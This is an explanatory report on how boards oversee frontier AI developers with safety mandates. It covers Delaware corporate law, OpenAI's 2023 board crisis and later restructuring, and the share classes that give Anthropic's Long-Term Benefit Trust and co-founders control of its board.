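# Board composition, term limits and conflict-of-interest rules at frontier AI developers with safety mandates

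## What does a board do, and what is a safety mandate?

A board of directors is the group with final authority over a corporation. Like every American corporation, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have boards. Both companies have also, in different ways, given their boards a duty to protect the public as well as investors, which is called a safety mandate. They build frontier AI, meaning systems at or near the limit of what AI can do, and both have warned that such systems could cause catastrophes. A safety mandate can be part of a company's charter, a contract or a committee's powers, and it requires the people overseeing AI development either to weigh public safety or to put it first. The requirement to weigh safety is much weaker, because a board can consider it carefully and still decide against it. How well either requirement protects the public depends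 on who picks the directors, how long they stay, what else they own or run, and who has to agree to changes in these arrangements.

### What directors do

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, so Delaware's rules matter most here. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the corporation or directs those who do. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching note on the statute, calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law because it gives the board, not the stockholders, power over management.

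Directors rarely use that power from day to day. They choose and can fire the chief executive, who hires everyone else. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) adds that boards approve budgets, pay and stock options, and guide long-term decisions such as whether to sell the company. Delaware courts also expect directors to oversee risk by keeping a working system for learning of serious dangers and responding to its warnings.

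A few directors can make major decisions. By default, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present carries a vote, so on a board of nine, three people can bind the company at a meeting of five. A board can also delegate most of its powers to a committee, though no committee may change the bylaws. The statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. This protection is sensible for a part-time job, but it also lets a board rely heavily on the people who built a new AI model when judging whether the model is dangerous.

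Directors owe two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate properly before deciding, so a director should read the test results before approving a product launch. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own interests, so a director has a loyalty problem if she approves the launch because she owns part of a supplier that will profit. Delaware treats disloyalty far more severely than carelessness. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, a company may excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal gain. Under the business judgment presumption, courts also assume that directors acted on good information and in good faith unless a challenger shows otherwise.

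Whoever challenges a board is nearly always a stockholder, because only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic pointed this out in 2023 when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose a majority of its directors. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used an exception to this rule, which lets a company give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause.

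In a typical startup, the most important stockholders are venture capital firms. Fan and Nguyen explain that these firms ask for board seats as a condition of investing and buy preferred shares that carry extra rights. The court cases the two scholars cite include one in which a venture firm came to own more than 65% of a startup and controlled its board, and another in which a founder ended up with 3% of his company.

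### Three legal forms

Directors of an ordinary company owe duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and stockholders enforce those duties. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is such a company, and *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) uses it as the conventional case for comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic. The duties are strictest when a company is for sale. Since the 1986 Delaware case *Revlon*, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors have more discretion when the company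 is not for sale, but how far they may favour people other than stockholders has long been disputed.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs OpenAI's business, are both PBCs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of ...". The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter does not weight or rank the three interests. PBC status alone is therefore a mandate to weigh safety rather than prioritize it, and only where safety falls within one of those interests.

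The form is weakest on enforcement. The statute provides that directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so somebody harmed by an AI system cannot sue the directors for balancing interests badly. Only stockholders can, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, 2% of which would be $30 billion. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, the threshold fell to $2 million.

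Stockholders who can bring a suit may still lose it. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to, yet Delaware judges first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, thirteen years after the state created the form. A private PBC that needed money had issued convertible debt to two existing investors, one of whom had two designees on the board. The debt would raise the investors' ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the special committee that had negotiated the deal, and the court dismissed their claims.

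Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that the judge held the *Revlon* goal of getting the best value for stockholders could not apply unaltered to a PBC, whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with others. Under the statute's safe harbour, which he then applied, a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a phrase he equated with corporate waste. The plaintiffs had attacked only the financial side of the process, which was not enough. Simmerman helped design Anthropic's Trust, and all three work at a firm that advises the company, so they are not neutral about the flexibility the ruling gives boards. However, the text of the statute supports their reading.

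Conflict-of-interest rules are therefore unusually important in a PBC. A disinterested and reasonably informed board can strike almost any balance between safety and profit, but directors who are not disinterested lose the safe harbour. Under the statute, owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict when directors balance these interests, unless it would in an ordinary company.

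At least every two years, PBC directors must also send stockholders a statement on how well the company has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The statute doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, but the company's certificate or bylaws can.

A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors serve its charitable purpose, and the main enforcer of that duty is the state attorney general, who supervises charities on the public's behalf. Many nonprofit boards are self-perpetuating, which means current members choose their successors. A nonprofit can also control a for-profit company by holding the right shares in it, as the OpenAI Foundation does with OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation's directors answer for the charitable mission, while the PBC's directors must balance that mission against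 investors' returns. A dual-board director, who sits on both boards, owes both duties.

In its Charter, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. In law a fiduciary duty is one that somebody can enforce, but humanity has no standing in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Anthropic's Trust has a similar gap because it is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal and has no beneficiaries who could complain of neglect. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it can be enforced by the company itself and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough.

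### Which rules are hard to change

Several layers of rules govern a board, and a safety provision is only as durable as the layer it is in. The table lists these layers from hardest to easiest to change.

| Layer | Who can normally change it | What usually sits there |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The state legislature | The PBC balancing duty; the limit of three classes of directors; ways to clear a conflicted deal |
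| Certificate of incorporation | The board proposes, then stockholders vote | The public benefit; special voting shares; sometimes board size or a classified board |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and also the board if the certificate allows | Board size; length of terms; qualifications for directors |
| Governance guidelines | The board | Term limits; caps on outside board seats; independence standards |
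| Committee charter | The board | A committee's membership, tasks and powers |
| Board policy | The board or a committee | Disclosure of outside interests; recusal, meaning stepping out of a discussion or vote |

A lower layer of rules cannot contradict a higher one. In *Frechter v. Zier*, a stockholder challenged a bylaw of the diet company Nutrisystem that required a supermajority vote to remove directors. The court found the bylaw invalid because the statute gives that power to a simple majority (National Law Review, 2017).

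The board controls its own guidelines, committee charters and policies, and the order among them is more custom than law. A board that puts a ten-year limit on service in its guidelines can waive the limit at its next meeting. These documents usually contain the detailed conflict-of-interest rules too, which is a concern because the PBC safe harbour depends so much on them. The statute does set a minimum standard. It does not forbid deals between a company and its directors, but it shields such a deal from challenge if fully informed, disinterested directors approve it, if disinterested stockholders do, or if the terms are fair.

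Part of the table is reversed for nonprofits. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter lets a nonprofit's governing body amend the certificate by its own majority unless the certificate requires someone else's approval. The certificate, which is the layer that binds a company's board most tightly, may therefore barely constrain a nonprofit's board. A contract with an outsider can make up for this, as the agreement OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 (the California memorandum) partly does.

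### Terms, term limits and classified boards

A term is the period a director serves before they must be re-elected or reappointed. A term limit caps the total time, or the number of terms, that one person may serve. A classified board is split into groups of directors whose terms end in different years.

If all six directors on a board have one-year terms, an investor with enough votes can replace them all at a single annual meeting. If the board is classified, with three pairs of directors serving three-year terms and one pair standing each year, the same investor wins two seats at the first meeting and has to wait for the second to hold four, a majority. Removing the others early is also harder, because stockholders can dismiss directors on a classified board only for cause unless the certificate provides otherwise. Delaware imposes no term limit, so a popular director could serve for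 thirty years under either arrangement. With a nine-year limit, a director who joined in 2027 would have to leave in 2036, whatever the voters wanted.

The Standard noted that companies once favoured classified boards as a defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since switched to annual elections. Anthropic, by contrast, plans to split its board into three classes once most of its co-founders have left and their special voting stock is gone. Slow turnover can support a safety mandate by protecting directors who hold back a profitable but dangerous product, but it also protects directors who have stopped asking about danger.

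### Why investors' control may not protect outsiders

Anthropic's case for departing from the usual arrangements rests on externalities, the costs or benefits that a deal between two parties imposes on a third who never agreed to it, as with pollution. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves to some degree because they bargain with the company and can refuse its terms, but the general public has no part in that bargaining. Stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, who are often paid in stock, and all of this pushes directors towards the stockholders' financial interests. This does little harm where externalities are small. Anthropic believes that AI's externalities could be unprecedentedly large, from threats to national security to "fundamental threats to humanity", and argued in 2023 that law and social norms had not caught up.

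Anthropic did not think that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) was enough. PBC status permits directors to consider the public but gives them no reason to, since investors are still the ones who can replace them. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described as a different kind of stockholder. The company had extreme events in mind, such as a choice between testing a model for catastrophic risk and being first to market. It did not expect trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions, where it thought safety and profit were mostly compatible.

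The argument about incentives is a good one, but it shows only that investors are poor guardians of the public, not that anyone else would be a good one. Directors told to serve three interests can defend nearly any decision by pointing to one of them, and if investors can no longer remove them, a lazy or self-serving board may be as secure as a principled one. Ordinary shares carry votes, but the founders' special share outvotes all the others combined on most matters. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) overstated this when it complained that public shareholders would have "zero voice" and must trust the founders to do right by humanity. Anthropic itself warned investors that its structure may make directors and managers hard to replace, as *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reported. The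 Trust's original design addressed the worry about unaccountable trustees by letting a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. But that returns final control to investors, whose incentives were the original problem.

Lévesque raises the opposite objection. She finds that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their different structures, all end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest, because training and running AI systems costs so much that they must keep raising money. If she is right, a board can be well protected from its investors' votes and still depend on their money.

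## What happened to OpenAI's board in 2023?

In November 2023 OpenAI's investors had no vote over its board. A nonprofit controlled the company, the nonprofit's directors chose new directors themselves, and investors held stakes only in a subsidiary. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI said it had warned investors that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. On 17 November the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within five days he had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him had agreed to leave the board.

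### From nine directors to six

OpenAI started in 2015 with two directors, Altman and Elon Musk, and for years its board changed often and quietly. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the membership from archived web pages and the nonprofit's tax filings, which sometimes conflict. In March 2019, OpenAI's blog listed Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, as a director, while its homepage and its tax filing for that year listed Sue Yoon instead. Zilis said her service began in 2020, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, a report from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

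Two directors had already left, officially over conflicts of interest. OpenAI said Musk left in 2018 because of potential conflicts, though journalists reported that he had tried and failed to take over. Holden Karnofsky joined in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he founded, gave OpenAI $30 million. He resigned in autumn 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board at about the same time. The board had nine directors at the start of 2022.

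| Director | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost both roles on 17 November 2023; returned as chief executive that month and as a director in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | Lost his board seat on 17 November and quit; returned as president |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted to fire Altman; left the board in November |
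| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted to fire Altman; stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to fire Altman; left in November |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher | Voted to fire Altman; left in November |
| Reid Hoffman | Venture capitalist and LinkedIn co-founder | Left in early 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Musk's companies | Left in March 2023 |
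| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman | Left in July 2023 |

Hoffman explained his departure in an online post reported by Malay Mail (2023). His venture firm, Greylock, was funding companies that paid OpenAI for its tools, and he had co-founded Inflection AI, which worked on similar technology. He said that he wanted to prevent conflicts and that none had arisen so far. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) reported instead that Altman had insisted he leave. Both accounts could be true, since the potential conflict was real and Altman may have been the one who decided it mattered.

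Zilis gave no public reason for leaving. She testified that in July 2022 she told Altman and Brockman that Musk was the father of her twins, and that the board considered the matter and let her stay. The relationship alone therefore doesn't explain her departure eight months later. A reader's comment under Loeber's timeline, citing Semafor, attributes it to Musk's growing public hostility to OpenAI. Hurd left to run for president, and probably had to, because an American charity may not take part in election campaigns.

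Nobody replaced any of the directors who left. After Musk left in 2018, D'Angelo joined within about two months. This time, the directors had been fighting for over a year, partly about who should fill the empty seats, according to *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison's summary of New York Times reporting.

The board's makeup may explain why neither side would give way. Three of the remaining six directors were executives (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three were outsiders (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). If they split along that line, neither group could appoint anyone, but if one director left, the opposing group would have a majority and could fill that seat and every later vacancy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison quotes, argues that Altman tried to break the deadlock by pushing Toner out over a paper she had co-written.

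That is an interpretation, but sworn testimony supports part of it. Toner said that after the paper came out in October 2023, Altman told her he was concerned about its content while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. The paper cited criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, and Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic. When lawyers in Musk's case questioned Sutskever in October 2025, he said he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and at one point supported it (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). No testimony shows that Altman had replacements in mind.

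### Five days in November

Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year but had not considered it feasible. He was waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which came with the departures of 2023. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony at the May 2026 trial that he had spent about a year collecting evidence against Altman.

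Sutskever took his concerns to the three outside directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the outside directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. He sent a similar memo about Brockman.

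On the afternoon of 16 November, the four directors held a 15-minute video call and voted one by one, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. They signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, The Verge (2026) reported. Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call the next day. He asked how he could help and promised to support his successor, but changed his mind within hours. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but hoped to keep him as an executive. He resigned that day. According to Brockman, whom Fan and Nguyen cite, Murati was the only manager who had known in advance.

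The public statement from OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for firing Altman, that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it included no examples. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, testified that he never received a more specific explanation, according to GeekWire. Toner gave her first extensive account in May 2024, accusing Altman of repeated dishonesty, Fortune (2024) reported. In the days after the firing, employees and investors had only the directors' word against Altman's.

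By Saturday 18 November both groups were pressing for Altman's return. That weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI into Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified that he did not know which side approached the other first. He remembered a call on which Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the idea was dropped almost at once. He opposed the merger and recalled Toner as the most supportive of the other directors.

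Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported that talks about bringing Altman back stalled on Sunday over the board's membership and role. The directors then hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Meyer (2023) described them that morning as already working for Microsoft.

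The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Hurd, who had left the board in July, and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter. Sutskever also signed a petition for Altman's return, three days after helping to fire him.

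Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply makes sense for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity, since such a charity need not survive if its survival does harm. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the circumstances that week were "definitely" not among them.

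By Tuesday Altman was negotiating who would sit on the new board, with advice from Microsoft. In a text thread that became an exhibit at the trial, Microsoft's executives suggested more than a dozen possible directors. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors, Google in one case and Amazon in the other. Altman then proposed a board of three: Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was too "mercurial". Altman was not enthusiastic either, but said he would agree to Summers to save the company, and asked whether Microsoft could accept the plan. OpenAI announced that board the same night.

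Under the compromise, Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left it. According to *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, directors who had fired Altman demanded an outside investigation as a condition of their departure. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed Altman about his own conditions, which Molo said included removing the old board and vetting the new one with Nadella's approval. Altman answered that he had returned at the board's invitation, California Insider reported. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024. Microsoft also received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July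 2024.

### Powers on paper and in practice

The directors kept their legal power throughout that week. Removing Altman and Brockman had cut the board to four, so the other three directors still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. The nonprofit had no stockholders who could vote them out. They could have refused to resign and stayed in control, but the company would have had few employees left.

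The directors could not control whether people would work for them. Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, wanted Altman back. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust, according to the trial notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). The directors also depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Microsoft was offering to hire everyone who left. Zilis recalled Nadella saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

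The board had been weak in another way for much longer, because it relied on Altman to tell it what the company was doing. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about that launch. The directors also found out late that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI-Microsoft body that reviewed risky models before release. Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, citing a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, recounts that an employee took McCauley aside after a board meeting and told her about it. Altman had just briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it.

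### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the events. Taylor and Summers, both of whom Altman had proposed as directors, oversaw the inquiry into his dismissal. Sutskever said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a six-paragraph summary.

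WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It criticised the directors for moving quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the loss of trust extended to Brockman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

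The finding that Altman's conduct did not require his removal does not clear him, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when his conduct doesn't force it to. The summary also does not address the most important question, whether Altman had misled the directors. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons, which establishes what the directors believed but not whether they were right. Even that conclusion is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding that there was no full inquiry, because the statement mentioned a "deliberative review process".

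On the day it published the summary, OpenAI returned Altman to the board and added three directors: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, then head of Instacart. It also announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and additional committees.

The full findings remain private. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) referred to a report from the lawyers that OpenAI withheld, but OpenAI's own summary mentions only briefings to the committee. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the two reporters that doubts about the review might require another investigation. Zilis, who had left the board before the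 firing, testified that nothing about the episode concerned her more than what she saw as the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened.

### Where the accounts differ

Toner and McCauley responded to the review at once. Their joint statement, printed in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They gave more detail in video depositions that the jury watched in May 2026. Toner described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single decisive act. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley spoke of repeated crises caused by Altman's conduct and of a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Murati complained that Altman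 would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman denied any intention to deceive the board and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". When Molo named four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them, he replied that he did not know what they had said but disagreed, The Mendocino Voice reported. But during private talks about his return, he had offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). He also acknowledged in an April 2026 blog post that he had made mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the dispute with the board, according to AI Directory.

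The accounts also seem to conflict over safety. Toner testified that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, while WilmerHale found that product safety did not prompt the firing. Both can be right if the directors' complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them, about safety or anything else. But the trust and safety concerns that WilmerHale separated overlap, because a board with a safety mandate needs reliable information to judge whether products are safe.

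Toner testified that GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, had not gone through the Deployment Safety Board and that Altman told the directors it didn't need to. Sutskever, relying on Murati, had made a similar allegation in his memo, but he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the review had taken place.

His testimony therefore adds less to hers than it seems to. He didn't check her stories with the colleagues they concerned because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." But he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little reason to exaggerate against it. Toner and McCauley had seen some of the failures for themselves. Zilis supports their account of the ChatGPT launch, though she has four children with Musk and was testifying in his lawsuit. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the court dismissed the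 suit after the jury sided with OpenAI. The evidence that Altman kept the board poorly informed is strong, but the evidence that he meant to deceive it is weaker because it depends more on other people's impressions of him.

### Too small, conflicted, inexperienced or powerless?

Loeber, writing the day after the firing, thought it would have been less likely if even one of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had stayed on the board. Sutskever's testimony supports this view, since four votes are a majority of six directors but not of nine. However, Zilis might have provided a fifth vote, because she also had doubts about Altman's candour. The size of the board helps explain why the vote passed but does little to explain why it was reversed. The deadlock over appointments was a more serious weakness, because it meant that every resignation shifted control of the company and nobody could restore the balance.

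Loeber also thought that three of the six directors had conflicts. D'Angelo was building Poe, a chat service that used OpenAI's technology and partly competed with it. Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, which had family ties to Anthropic through Karnofsky. The merger talks make the Anthropic connection look worse in hindsight. But the case against Altman came mainly from his own senior executives, and Loeber did not accuse any director of acting on a conflict. D'Angelo had the most direct conflict, and he was the only one of the four whom both sides accepted on the new board.

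The evidence for inexperience is better. Sutskever said the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced" in board matters. His memo suggested people the directors might talk to, but he could not recall any discussion of doing so. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way. Nadella called the board's handling of it "amateur city". A more experienced board might have hired lawyers first, documented its reasons and made sure its interim chief executive would support the decision. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book extract by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that the directors came to distrust Altman but never persuaded the executives and staff.

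Preparation also carried risks, because anyone else the directors consulted might have warned Altman, and Sutskever believed Altman would then have stopped them. Board experience doesn't guarantee attention to safety either. When asked why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in the field.

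The last explanation is that no set of rules would have helped, because the staff could leave. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, takes the episode as a sign that oversight of AI companies may be weaker than it looks. Critics who petitioned California's attorney general in 2025 argued that employees had backed Altman to protect their financial stakes. OpenAI replied that there was "zero support" for this. The directors faced the same threat of departures whether the staff were loyal, worried about their shares or angry at how the board had behaved.

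This explains the reversal better than the other three, but it doesn't show that the reversal was inevitable. Murati shared many of the directors' complaints and had supplied much of their evidence, yet she still objected to how they acted. If they had presented their case to her colleagues, some of the 670 might not have signed. It is impossible to know how many, and because Microsoft was offering every employee a job, the directors would have needed to keep a large share of them.

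## Who appoints and removes the directors?

OpenAI's directors chose one another in 2023, and the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, still do. Since the restructuring of October 2025, the Foundation has also appointed every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can remove any of them, using powers attached to its Class N shares. Microsoft, other investors and employees own most of the PBC's value but appoint none of its directors.

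At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust picks most of the directors, and the co-founders' votes decide the rest. The two groups also appear to share control of one seat, whose holder could decide a close vote.

### The same people on two boards

At the end of 2025 the Foundation's board had eight members. Five had been involved in the events of 2023 and early 2024: Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman. The other three were Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor. Every member except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board.

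David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American custody bank BNY, joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). If no one else joined or left, the Foundation then had ten directors, nine of whom also made up the PBC's board. Taylor chairs both boards. Dina read the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, which OpenAI was considering for as early as 2027.

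The extensive overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's power to remove PBC directors. Suppose the PBC's board votes five to four to release a model, and the four dissenters believe the release betrays the Foundation's mission. All nine also sit on the Foundation's board, where Kolter is the only other member. Even if he sides with the dissenters, the Foundation's board splits five to five and cannot replace anyone. The dissenters would need one of the five to vote with them as a Foundation director. That could happen, because directors owe different duties on the two boards, but that director would be opposing a decision they had just supported. California's and Delaware's attorneys general set conditions on how far the two boards may overlap.

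The removal power is more useful against one director than against a majority. The other dual-board directors could remove Altman from the PBC's board at any time, even if its investors objected.

Altman and D'Angelo are the only directors on this list who served before the firing in 2023. The others owe their seats, directly or through later appointments, to the three-person board that Altman proposed while negotiating his return. Outsiders don't vote on who joins a self-perpetuating board, so it can preserve a founding purpose for decades, but one unusual week can also shape it long after the people involved have left.

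### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 November, describes five classes of common stock. Two of the classes have one share each, and those two shares determine who sits on the board.

The Trust holds the Class T share. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. The Class T share has no economic value and generally carries no vote on anything else.

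Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders, holds the Class F share. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that stockholders decide together, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose.

The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Together they have 49.9% of the general vote, however many Anthropic issues. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no vote unless the law requires one. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry a vote on a few special matters.

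The Trust and the founders vote in separate elections, and between them they can fill the whole board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it would therefore be a mistake to add their powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally could not change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

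The founders' control has little to do with how much of the company they own. Their holdings, listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. On those figures, the founders own about a tenth of Anthropic. They can vote their Class A shares as well, so when all seven agree they control at least 55% of the general vote.

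The founders don't need to agree, though. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority directs the entire 50.1%. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted that any four of the seven can outvote the other three and every outside investor combined. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the remaining six split evenly over a candidate for the board. If 60% of the Class A votes go to her, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and she wins. The public has real power in this case only because the founders disagree.

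A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still keep a vote in the LLC. The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven original founders for 90 days. Until then, a majority takes fewer votes as founders leave. Six founders still need four votes, but five need only three. When three founders remain, two of them can direct the 50.1%.

### The Trust's path to a majority

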